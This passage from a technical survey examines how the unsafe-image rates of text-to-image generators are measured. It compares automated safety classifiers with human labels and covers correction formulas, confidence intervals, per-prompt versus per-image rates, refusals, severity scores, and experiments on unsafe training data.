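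Some of these failures occur because the datasets and the classifier define harm differently. SMID contains many kinds of morally bad scenes, and *UnsafeBench* includes spam, deception and illegal activity, for which the classifier has no heads. An evaluator who wants to measure all 11 *UnsafeBench* categories would still get a poor estimate from the classifier.

The last row shows the scores for flagging every image as unsafe. No judge in the table beats this on SMID, and only ImageGuard beats it on *UnsafeBench*. Flagging everything is not a sensible method, since it would give a safe ratio of zero, but its scores show that an F1 of 0.5 can mean little when many of the images are unsafe.

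Published scores for a single tool can also conflict. The Stable Diffusion filter has an F1 of 0.358 in the first column, but *Unsafe Diffusion* reported 0.55 on 320 images that appear to come from the same set. The two teams probably ran the filter differently.

Tests on outside data can also overstate a classifier's accuracy. The version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues trained on *UnsafeBench* had an average F1 of 0.836 on five other collections, close to its 0.844 on the *UnsafeBench* test images. But three of the five collections seem to contain only unsafe images (pornography, self-harm and violent behaviour), so false positives could not lower the scores on them. On the two collections with safe images, the F1 was 0.675 and 0.557.

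A stricter test is to have people label images from a generator that supplied none of the classifier's training data. Li and colleagues tested ImageGuard this way with images from HunyuanDiT. ImageGuard's kappa with the human labels was 0.656 for toxic content and 0.606 for privacy. CLIP, which had no safety training, scored 0.169 and 0.080.

### A check on 400 generated images

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated judges with human labellers before choosing one to score 82,880 generated images. On 400 generated images, the Stable Diffusion filter agreed with the human labels 59.0% of the time and the five-head classifier 73.5%. OpenAI's Moderation API, an online service that checks text and images for harmful content, agreed 89.2% of the time. The labellers' kappa was 0.786, well above the values near 0.5 in the two studies by Qu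 and colleagues, so their labels were a more reliable standard.

With 400 images, each percentage has a margin of error of three to five points, so the order of the three judges is clear. The study defined unsafe content by the same five categories as *Unsafe Diffusion*, so mismatched categories are unlikely to explain why the five heads were wrong on more than a quarter of the images. Newer generators may be part of the reason, because the classifier was trained on the output of models from 2022 and earlier.

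Agreement also limits the error in the safe ratio. If a judge is wrong on 10.8% of the images, its safe ratio for the set is off by at most 10.8 percentage points, and by less if false positives and misses offset each other. The limit is 26.5 points for the five heads and 41 for the Stable Diffusion filter. Determining whether the ratio is too high or too low would require recall and the false-positive rate.

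An earlier test suggests that the Stable Diffusion filter undercounts unsafe images. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that lead to unsafe images, the filter caught only about 40% of the images that people had called unsafe. At that recall, and without false positives, the measured unsafe rate would be 8% for a generator whose true rate was 20%.

### Telling the judge what to look for

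A vision-language judge can do much better when told which objects or actions would make an image harmful. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. For each prompt, people listed the visual elements that made the resulting images risky. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, then received an image and the list for its prompt, and answered yes or no.

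The method reached an average accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 71.0% for the same model given only a definition of the harm category. The table shows some of the categories.

| Category | Q16 | NSFW Detector | Qwen with category definition | Qwen with list of elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 10.5% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Weapons and conflicts | 79.2% | 2.6% | 77.2% | 96.2% |
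| Bloody content | 88.5% | 2.2% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Terrifying content | 94.8% | 1.9% | 97.7% | 92.2% |
| Illegal trade | 21.4% | 22.7% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Logos | 0.2% | 0.3% | 63.6% | 95.2% |
| Political figures | 32.8% | 0.1% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Average of all 14 | 47.9% | 17.1% | 71.0% | 91.8% |

The list helped most where the harm depends on context. An exchange of goods, for example, does not look illegal unless the model identifies the goods as something like ivory. The list made little difference for blood or pornography, which the model already recognised. A larger model still benefited from the list. The version with 32 billion parameters averaged 72.8% with definitions alone and 89.5% with the list.

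Zhang and colleagues describe the 91.8% as accuracy on risky images, so it is effectively recall. It doesn't measure the false-positive rate, and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The method also needs a human-written list of elements for each prompt, and it checks only for those elements. If a prompt about theft produces a nude figure and no theft, the judge should answer "no", and the image counts as safe.

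### Judges in 2026

Recent dedicated judges have not clearly improved on the 2024 results. In 2026, Song and colleagues ran nine models on the *UnsafeBench* test images. F1 here is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge | F1 on *UnsafeBench* |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion parameters | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 41.7 |
| QwenGuard, 7 billion | 43.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 47.3 |
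| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | 48.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3 billion | 61.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 62.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion | 64.1 |

Only the last three score higher than the 57 that a judge would get by flagging every image. Two of them are the team's own models, and Piao and colleagues built the third, SafeGuard-VL. GPT-4V scored 71.7 on the test images in 2024. The two studies used different instructions, so the gap does not prove that the newer judges are worse, but a recent release date does not guarantee agreement with human labels.

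Song and colleagues tested newer commercial models only on their own benchmark of changing policies, where fixed rules determine the correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 70.6, GPT-5.4 57.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 39.8, compared with 90.1 for people. Many of the models found nudity and violence easier than regulated goods, brands, private data and text inside images. Performance is therefore still uneven, as *UnsafeBench* found in 2024, though the pattern is different.

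Newer generators can draw readable documents, diagrams and screenshots, which has also created a kind of harm that most judges were not built to find. Examples include a forged record or a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous advice on medicines. These images do not look shocking. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this functional visual harm because the danger lies in what the image helps someone do. They tested judges on 500 generated images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same types.

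| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL with a general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL with separate conditions | 80.4% | 0% |
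| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

LlavaGuard's labels would give the 500 harmful images a safe ratio of 98.4%. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images almost equally often, so its flags gave almost no information about this kind of harm. Neither classifier's policy was written for forged records. Giving Llama Guard 4 the prompt along with the image nearly tripled its recall, presumably because the prompt often reveals a purpose that the image alone does not.

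The last two rows use a method from Zhu and colleagues. For each of five harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority, the model checks three conditions: the image has the relevant content, the harm is substantial, and the image's design supports it. The image counts as unsafe if all three hold for at least one function and no harmless context, such as a warning, cancels the harm. The method takes an average of 1.57 model calls per image.

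The gain is large, but the method uses the same five functions that define the benchmark, which gives it an advantage. GPT-5.4 also helped write the benchmark's prompts. Zero false positives among 200 images is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

### From a benchmark to another evaluation

An evaluator cannot simply apply a judge's score from one of these benchmarks to new images, partly because the benchmark's labels follow one guideline. A judge that labels a picture of a vaccination safe can lose points on *UnsafeBench* even if the evaluator would agree with the judge. When Piao and colleagues scored judges on one set of images under five policies, the larger LlavaGuard model's score ranged from 16.7 to 66.1 out of 100.

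*UnsafeBench* discarded unreadable images, but these can be common. When Leng and colleagues ran 50 structurally complex prompts from 4chan through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 80% of the images were damaged, showing random pixels or fragments of text instead of a scene. Across all the generators in that test, the Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. Those labels may well be correct, but an *UnsafeBench* score doesn't measure how another classifier would label such images.

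A classifier's overall recall also depends on the mix of harms in the evaluation, even if its recall within each category stays the same. With the recall figures from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Q16 would catch 86% of unsafe images if nine in ten were terrifying and the rest pornographic, but 19% if the proportions were reversed.

Results by category are therefore more useful than an overall score if they include recall and the false-positive rate. An evaluator can weight them by each category's expected share of the new evaluation, but the resulting estimate may still be inaccurate if the generator's style or the labeling guideline differs from that in the original test. Having people label a few hundred images from the new evaluation avoids these problems, because the sample matches the evaluation's generator, guideline and mix of categories.

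## The arithmetic of the safe ratio

An evaluator can also use hand-labelled images from an evaluation to correct the safe ratio with a short formula. The counts published in *Unsafe Diffusion* are enough to show how the formula works, where it fails, and how strongly the result depends on the mix of prompts.

### Reweighting the prompts

Qu and colleagues published an unsafe rate for each of their four prompt sets. The counts of unsafe images and the shares in this table follow from those rates.

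| Prompt set | Images | Unsafe images | Unsafe rate | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 6,000 | 950 | 15.83% | 34.9% |
| Lexica prompts | 4,848 | 1,344 | 27.72% | 28.2% |
| Template prompts | 360 | 182 | 50.56% | 2.1% |
| Harmless captions | 6,000 | 30 | 0.50% | 34.9% |
| All | 17,208 | 2,506 | 14.56% | 100% |

The overall rate q is a weighted average of the four rates, where each weight w is a set's share of the images:

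q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + w₄q₄

The team generated the same number of images for every prompt, so each source's weight depends only on how many prompts it supplied. Other weights are just as defensible. Dropping the captions gives an unsafe rate of 22.1%, and weighting the four sets equally gives 23.7%. If 99% of requests resembled the captions and 1% resembled the Lexica prompts, the unsafe rate would be about 0.8%. The safe ratio for the same labels therefore ranges from 76% to 99%, depending on the weights.

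The weights also affect the ranking of the generators. The middle two columns are calculated from the published rates and are not in the paper.

| Generator | All images pooled | Without captions | Four sets counted equally | 4chan posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 18.9% | 28.9% | 31.6% | 18.1% |
| DALL·E mini | 16.6% | 25.2% | 31.5% | 15.5% |
| Latent Diffusion | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.4% | 22.0% |
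| DALL·E 2 stand-in | 7.2% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 7.7% |

Stable Diffusion has the highest rate of unsafe images when all images are pooled, but it ties with DALL·E mini when each set counts equally, and Latent Diffusion has a higher rate on the 4chan posts. Only the DALL·E 2 stand-in has the same rank in every comparison.

The choice of prompts may also have put Stable Diffusion at a disadvantage. Lexica collects prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion. Qu and colleagues kept the 500 posts from 4chan whose text best matched the images Stable Diffusion had made from them in a preliminary run. Both sets therefore favour prompts that this generator follows well, and a generator that follows a harmful prompt well is more likely to produce a harmful image.

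### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let p be the true unsafe rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share r of the unsafe images and a share f of the safe ones, so the measured rate m is:

m = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − f) ÷ (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same result under its usual name, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from a 1978 paper. In the earlier example with 100 hypothetical images, the judge had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and flagged 24% of the images. The correction gives (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%, which is the share that people called unsafe.

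The held-out test in *Unsafe Diffusion* implies a false-positive rate of 4% to 5%. If the 320 test images had the same mix as all 800 labelled images, 88 were unsafe and 232 were safe. With a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.87, the classifier flagged about 79 images, 69 of them correctly. The other ten were false positives, which is 4.3% of the safe images. Starting from the published accuracy instead gives just over 5%. The calculations below use 4.5%.

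With these values, the overall rate of 14.56% becomes (14.56 − 4.5) ÷ (78 − 4.5) = 13.7%. The change is small because misses and false positives nearly cancel at this rate. They cancel exactly when the true rate is:

p = f ÷ (f + 1 − r)

For this classifier, that is 17%. It overstates lower unsafe rates and understates higher ones.

False positives matter more for the earlier estimate that 3.46% to 5.80% of the generators' training images were unsafe, because these rates are far below 17%. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 4% to 5% would flag a similar share of a collection with no unsafe images. The correction turns 5.80% into 1.8% and 3.46% into −1.4%, which is impossible.

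*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem for social-media content. In its example, 0.1% of items break a policy, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless items. The measured rate is 90% higher than the true rate because about half the flags are false.

### Where the correction fails

The negative result shows that the false-positive rate cannot be 4.5% for every kind of image. The harmless captions are a clearer case, because the classifier flagged only 0.50% of their images. Applying the 4.5% rate to them would give a true unsafe rate of −5.4%, or about −330 unsafe images out of 6,000. The overall figure of 13.7% includes this negative number.

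Some of the 30 flagged caption images were in fact unsafe. When Qu and colleagues looked through them, they found that a caption about a teddy bear asleep on a woman's bosom had led Stable Diffusion to produce sexually explicit images.

A better calculation separates the captions from the provocative prompts. About 80 of the 320 test images came from captions, and nearly all of them must have been safe. If the ten false positives all came from the remaining 150 or so safe images, the false positive rate for provocative prompts was about 6.6%. The corrected unsafe rate for those prompts would then be 21.7%, against a measured 22.1%. The corrected unsafe rate for all 17,208 images would be about 14%.

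Nobody measured the classifier's errors on the training images. If its false-positive rate was 0.5%, as it may have been for the captions, the measured unsafe share of 5.29% for Stable Diffusion's training data becomes 6.2% after correction. If the false-positive rate was 4.5%, the corrected share is 1.1%. The higher rate is plausible, since about three-quarters of the flagged images were political and the classifier did badly on political web images in *UnsafeBench*. The published range is therefore weak evidence about how much of the training data was unsafe.

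A later test suggests that the error rate on provocative prompts can also be much higher than 6.6%. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion, after first checking two possible judges against human labels. The check used 75 prompts, 45 of them from *Unsafe Diffusion*. Two people labelled 2,250 images, and the 1,992 on which they agreed were kept: 295 unsafe and 1,697 safe. The five-head classifier was right on 74.3% of these, so it made 512 errors. Even if it missed all 295 unsafe images, at least 217 of the safe ones were wrongly flagged, a false-positive rate of at least 12.8%. Using 12.8% with the original recall, the corrected unsafe rate for provocative prompts in *Unsafe Diffusion* would be 14.2% instead of 21.7%.

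The original recall may not be correct either. According to another table by Wu and colleagues, the classifier flagged about 291 of the 2,250 images. With that few flags, it could have made 512 errors only if it caught at most 37 of the 295 unsafe images. Its recall would then be 12.5% or less, slightly below its false-positive rate, so it would have been no better than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with its other results, so one of the published figures may be wrong.

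The correction cannot make such a judge's results reliable. The formula assumes that recall exceeds the false-positive rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the two are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies every error, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. On the forged records and similar images in *FVH-Bench*, ShieldGemma 2 had a recall of 5.6% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%, so an error of one percentage point in its measured rate would shift the corrected rate by 1,000 percentage points.

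A measured rate of zero is no more reliable, because the formula then returns zero or less however poor the judge's recall is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for automated customer conversations, concludes that a reported rate of 0% does not limit how high the true rate could be unless people have checked some of the cases.

Comparisons between generators are less fragile. If a judge makes the same errors on both, the false-positive rate drops out of the difference:

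p₁ − p₂ = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ (r − f)

The correction then keeps the order of the generators and widens the gaps between them. For example, the 3.4-point gap between Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion becomes 4.6 points. But the order may be wrong if the generators differ in style, as in the earlier case of nude photographs and paintings.

An evaluator can have people label a random sample of the images under evaluation instead of borrowing the judge's error rates from another test. Suppose the judge flags 24% of all images as unsafe. In a sample of 300, it flags 22% and people flag 18%. The judge is four points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version, PPI++, that gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. Each generator tested needs a labeled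 sample of its own images.

### Counting images and counting prompts

Suppose an evaluator gives each of N prompts K tries, and let b be 1 for an unsafe image and 0 for a safe one. For image k of prompt i, the two rates are:

image-level rate = (1 ÷ NK) × Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢₖ

prompt-level rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ maxₖ bᵢₖ

The maximum is 1 if any of the prompt's K images is unsafe. On the same images, the prompt-level rate is at least as high as the image-level rate and at most K times as high.

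*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* reports both rates for the I2P prompts, using ten images per prompt. The table compares two open generators with and without SAeUron, a defence that suppresses selected features inside the generator. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

| Generator | Image-level rate | Prompt-level rate | Unsafe images per affected prompt |
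|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 24.74% | 53.97% | 4.6 of 10 |
| FLUX.1 Dev with SAeUron | 21.02% | 57.31% | 3.7 of 10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.71% | 77.79% | 5.9 of 10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with SAeUron | 39.64% | 84.11% | 4.7 of 10 |

SAeUron lowers the image-level rate of both generators but raises the prompt-level rate, because it leaves fewer unsafe images spread over more prompts. With this defence, a user who generates one picture is somewhat safer, but a user who generates ten is more likely to see at least one unsafe image.

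The size of the gap between the two rates depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. If prompt i yields an unsafe image with probability pᵢ, the expected image-level rate is the average of pᵢ, and the expected prompt-level rate is the average of:

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K

Friedrich and colleagues measured this spread in *No Safe Dose*. They took a generator trained only on images that LlavaGuard had classified as safe and ran it on 256 test prompts with 16 seeds each, producing 4,096 images. LlavaGuard classified 15.58% of these as unsafe. Across the 16 seeds, 57% of the prompts produced no unsafe images, 40% produced them for some seeds, and 2% produced them for every seed. The prompt-level rate for 16 tries was therefore about 43%. The rate would have been 93% if every prompt had carried the same 15.58% risk.

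A prompt-level rate means little without the number of tries, because more tries can only raise it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this objection to many comparisons of attacks on AI systems. They say that comparing a "best of many tries" rate with a one-try rate is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Both numbers can be accurate, but the difference between them does not show which treatment is better. A larger sample does not help, because the two numbers estimate different quantities.

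False positives also inflate the prompt-level rate more than the image-level rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 4.5% of safe images, its errors are independent, and a prompt counts as unsafe if any of its ten images is flagged. A generator that never produced an unsafe image would then have a measured unsafe rate of 4.5% at the image level and 37% at the prompt level. In practice, errors on similar images tend to coincide, which lowers the prompt-level rate. To correct a prompt-level rate, an evaluator needs the judge's recall and false-positive rate for whole sets of K images, not for single images. *Catching One in Five* warns of a similar mismatch in its own correction, where the recall and the measured rate refer to different units.

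### Standard errors and dependent images

A percentage from a finite sample varies by chance. If n images are independent and a share q of them is unsafe, the standard error is:

SE = √(q(1 − q) ÷ n)

About 95% of the time, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. For the regeneration test, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.1558 × 0.8442 ÷ 4,096) = 1.11 percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues published this same interval, so their interval treats the 4,096 images as independent.

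But the images came from only 256 prompts. After 15 safe pictures of a bowl of fruit, a sixteenth adds almost no information about how the generator handles other requests. If all 16 images of every prompt always had the same label, the test would be worth no more than 256 images. In general, N prompts with K images each are worth this many independent images:

NK ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the labels of two images from the same prompt. It is 0 if the prompt has no effect on the label and 1 if all images from a prompt share a label.

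The paper does not calculate limits on the true interval, but its published percentages make this possible. They fit 147 prompts that were never unsafe, 103 that were sometimes unsafe and 6 that always were. The interval is narrowest, at ±2.5 points, if all 103 prompts in the middle group gave unsafe images equally often, for about a third of their seeds. It is widest, at ±4.0 points, if each of them gave either one or 15 unsafe images out of 16. The 4,096 images therefore gave only as much precision as about 310 to 790 independent ones. The ±1.11 would have been justified if each image had come from a different prompt.

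These wider intervals apply if the 256 prompts represent a larger population of prompts. If only those 256 matter, the uncertainty comes only from the seeds, and a similar calculation gives intervals between ±0.5 and ±0.9 points. Friedrich and colleagues used the test to compare the same prompts before and after a change to the generator, so ±1.11 is, if anything, too wide.

The same reasoning applies to *Unsafe Diffusion*, which made three images per prompt with each generator. The interval for Stable Diffusion's rate of 18.92% is ±1.2 points if the three images are independent and ±2.0 points if all three always get the same label. On the template set, which has only 30 prompts, DALL·E mini produced 69 unsafe images out of 90 and Stable Diffusion produced 62. The interval for Stable Diffusion's 68.89% is between ±10 and ±17 points, so this difference is weak evidence of which generator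 is worse on such prompts.

### Resampling by prompt

An evaluator does not need to know ρ to get a suitable interval. A method called the cluster bootstrap estimates it directly from the labels:

1. Draw N prompts at random from the N in the evaluation, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the images of each drawn prompt together and calculate the unsafe rate.
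3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two generators, the evaluator subtracts one's rate from the other's for each prompt and then resamples these differences. This removes the variation that both generators share because some prompts are more provocative than others. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) uses this method to compare two ways of rewriting prompts. For each of its 200 prompts, the study averages 12 differences, from four generators with three seeds each, and it then resamples the prompts 100,000 times.

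*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) uses the cluster bootstrap for commercial image-editing services, with three repetitions per input image. It warns that treating the repetitions as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

Prompts can also depend on one another. The 404 Lexica prompts in *Unsafe Diffusion* came from 66 search words, and the 30 template prompts differ in only one phrase. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts with harmful meanings specific to one culture, several for each documented symbol, gesture or practice. For such a collection, resampling whole groups of related prompts gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty better than resampling single prompts does.

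A corrected rate needs a wider interval, because the judge's error rates are estimates too. Ten false positives among 232 safe images are compatible with an underlying false-positive rate from 2.4% to 7.8%. Across that range, the corrected overall rate for *Unsafe Diffusion* falls from 16% to 10%, even if the recall of 0.78 is exact. This uncertainty is larger than the sampling uncertainty from 17,208 images, so labelling more images by hand would narrow the interval more than generating more images would.

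*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of overlapping comments in scientific reviews, combines the two sources of uncertainty. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resamples the 82 reviewed papers, draws new values for the judge's recall and false-positive rate from the range that 164 labelled pairs allow, and applies the correction. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, also resamples the labelled data together with the results. Neither procedure accounts for judge error rates that differ between kinds of material, and the study of reviewers describes its assumption on this point as untested.

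### Seeds for training and generation

A study of a training method has another source of random variation, because the same method produces a different model with each training seed. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the filtered data and generated 10,000 images from each model with each of five generation seeds. The 25 unsafe rates range from 11.4% to 20.1%, a much wider spread than the ±0.7 points given by the formula for 10,000 independent images.

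The table with these rates probably contains an error. For the models trained on filtered data, the first row (one training seed with five generation seeds) is identical to the first column (five training seeds with one generation seed): 16.6, 11.4, 19.5, 18.8 and 19.6. The first row and column also match for the models trained on unfiltered data. Independent measurements would almost never match this way, so the team may have copied one set of results into the wrong cells. For one training seed, changing the generation seed once also raises the rate from about 14% to 19.9%, although chance should move it by only about half a point over 10,000 prompts.

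The published interval for the mean of the 25 rates, 16.7% to 18.8%, assumes that the rates are independent, but they come from only five trained models. Taking each model's average as one observation gives a wider interval of 15.3% to 20.1%, if the table can be trusted. In a separate check, Friedrich and colleagues trained a second model on the filtered data and found almost the same rate as for the first, 15.60% against 15.62%. That result contradicts the table, in which the same two training seeds average 14.5% and 17.2%.

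### Averaging over categories

Evaluators who report one rate for several harm categories can pool all the images or average the category rates. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, uses the second method. It averages the subcategory rates within each category and then averages across categories, so that a category with many prompts does not dominate the result.

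Pooling all the images and averaging the category rates equally give similar results when the categories have similar sizes and rates. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on I2P, pooling gives 45.7%, and an equal average of the seven published category rates gives 47.5%. The difference grows when a large category has an unusual rate, as the harmless captions did in *Unsafe Diffusion*.

Equal weights can also magnify noise. Jang and colleagues have 592 political prompts for Europe and only 10 sexual prompts for North America. If these two groups counted equally, one sexual prompt would have as much influence as about 59 political ones. A pooled ratio measures the safe share of all images in the test, while an equal average treats each kind of harm as equally important. Readers can calculate either if the evaluator publishes the rate and number of images for each category.

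### Refusals and damaged images

As the figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed, refusals make the result depend on whether the evaluator divides by requests or by images. If the service delivers an image for a share a of requests and a share u of those images is unsafe, the two unsafe rates are:

unsafe rate per image = u

unsafe rate per request = a × u

The share a can be low even for ordinary requests. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how well generators depict less well-known cultures, asked for pictures of food, clothing, buildings and people. DALL·E 3 delivered 97.6% of the requested food images but only 33.5% of those in the "People" group, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 delivered 98.8%.

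These shares can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of the first generator's delivered images of people were unsafe and 5% of the second's. The first would be twice as bad per image but slightly better per request, at 3.4% against 4.9%. Refusals can also affect the rate per image. If a filter blocks the most provocative prompts, that rate partly reflects the mildness of the prompts that remain. Comparing two generators only on prompts that both answered removes this difference, but it leaves out the prompts on which their safeguards disagree.

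Damaged images raise the safe ratio without making the generator safer in any useful sense. Early in training, Friedrich and colleagues' models produced only noise, which LlavaGuard never classified as unsafe. Their safe ratio was therefore 100%, and the team left these results out. If 20% of a generator's images are unreadable and counted as safe, and 25% of the rest are unsafe, the measured unsafe rate is 20%.

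Damaged images can also lower the safe ratio. When Friedrich and colleagues trained one model for too long on a small set of harmless images, its pictures broke down into artefacts that LlavaGuard flagged as unsafe. An evaluator therefore has to count damaged images separately and check how the judge labels them.

### Weighting by severity

The safe ratio counts a bruise and a massacre alike if the judge flags both. A severity score gives them different weights:

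severity score = sum of the ratings of all outputs ÷ number of outputs

Lee and colleagues score a refusal 0, a harmless output 1, a moderately risky output 2 and a highly risky output 3. Three vision-language judges rate each output, and the team averages their ratings. The judges' average had a correlation of 0.96 with the average human rating.

| Model, making images from text | Unsafe rate | Severity score |
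|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 0.78 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 1.32 |

Gemini 2.5 has a slightly higher unsafe rate than Nexus-GEN, an open model, but a much lower severity score. Refusals lower the score, so Gemini 2.5's unsafe images are not necessarily milder. The severity score is roughly 1, minus the share of refusals, plus the unsafe rate, plus the share of highly risky outputs. By this formula, Gemini 2.5's refusals exceeded its highly risky outputs by about 12 percentage points. Nexus-GEN has no filter that refuses requests, so its score cannot fall below 1.

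If refusals had scored 1, like harmless images, Gemini 2.5 would score at least 1.44. It would then score worse than Nexus-GEN if more than about 21% of its outputs were highly risky. The order thus depends on the debatable choice to treat a refusal as better than a harmless image. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score of 0. Publishing the number of outputs at each level lets readers apply other weights.

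### What to report beside a safe ratio

Releasing the label of every image, together with its prompt and seed, would let readers calculate most of these figures themselves. Where that is not possible, a study can publish:

- the number of images and the unsafe rate for each prompt set and each harm category
- the judge's recall and false-positive rate on human-labelled images from the same evaluation, with the counts behind them
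- the number of images per prompt, with both the image-level and the prompt-level rate
- an interval from resampling prompts, and the number of separately trained models if the study tests a training method
- the number of requests, refusals and damaged images, and how each enters the ratio
- the number of outputs at each level of severity, if the judge gives one

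## Controlled experiments on what moves the ratio

A generator's safe ratio depends on its training data, its safeguards, the prompts and the judge. Experiments can measure the effect of each by changing it and holding the others fixed.

### Training sets with a known unsafe share

Friedrich and colleagues trained one type of generator on image sets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million captioned, AI-generated pictures, of which LlavaGuard classified about 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. They removed these to make a set with 0% unsafe images, and added copies of them to make sets with 5% and 9.6%. They kept the architecture, the number of training steps and the random seed the same. Each model made 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial ones.

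| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe rate, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Unsafe training images raised the unsafe rate only for adversarial prompts. The figures for harmless prompts come from 5 to 12 flagged images per model, so the test could have missed a rise of a few images per thousand.

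The effect levels off, with less than one point between 5% and 9.6%. The team fitted a curve to these four models and three others trained on smaller sets. For an unsafe share of p percent, the curve gives an unsafe rate, also in percent, of:

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ ÷ (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

Half of the possible rise occurs by p = 1.2, and the rate never exceeds about 27%. That ceiling is an extrapolation, because no training set had more than 9.6% unsafe images.

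To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from that of their number, the team put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of only one million. The unsafe rate was 26.2%, close to that of the large set with the same share and well above the 20.6% of the large set with the same number. But training on the smaller set also repeated each unsafe image about 26 times, compared with three times for the original set, because every model was trained on 25.6 million images, counting repeats. In another run, where 0.6% of the images were unsafe, doubling the length of training barely changed the unsafe rate (18.4% to 18.8%). Repetition could still matter at higher shares, which this run did not test.

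The kind of unsafe image matters too. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but their category accounted for only 0.8 points of the 9.8-point rise in the unsafe rate between the 0% and 9.6% models. Nudity, violence and sexual content together accounted for 6.0 points.

The 16.6% unsafe rate of the model trained on no flagged images is more surprising. Unsafe training images that LlavaGuard missed explain little of it, because removing every image that any of four judges flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Replacing the generator's text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to ignore unsafe concepts, lowered the rate to 9.6%. Training on real photographs that LlavaGuard classed as safe raised it to 23.1%.

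Friedrich and colleagues suspect that a generator can assemble an unsafe picture from parts it learned from safe ones. False positives may also contribute, since only classifiers scored the images and most of the prompts were provocative. The second training run reproduced the figure and the rates for the 1.2% and 9.6% sets almost exactly.

### Four judges on the same images

The team also scored the outputs and the training images with three other judges.

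| Judge | Original training set | Outputs of 0% model | Outputs of 1.2% model | Relative rise in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 16.6% | 20.6% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 2.43% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.76% | 9.2% | 11.0% | 20% |

The four judges' measured unsafe rates differ by a factor of two, but with every judge the 0% model has the lowest rate, followed by the 1.2% model and then the 5% model. The relative rise is also roughly the same across judges. If a judge has few false positives, its measured rate is about its recall times the true rate, so the recall cancels out when one rate is divided by another.

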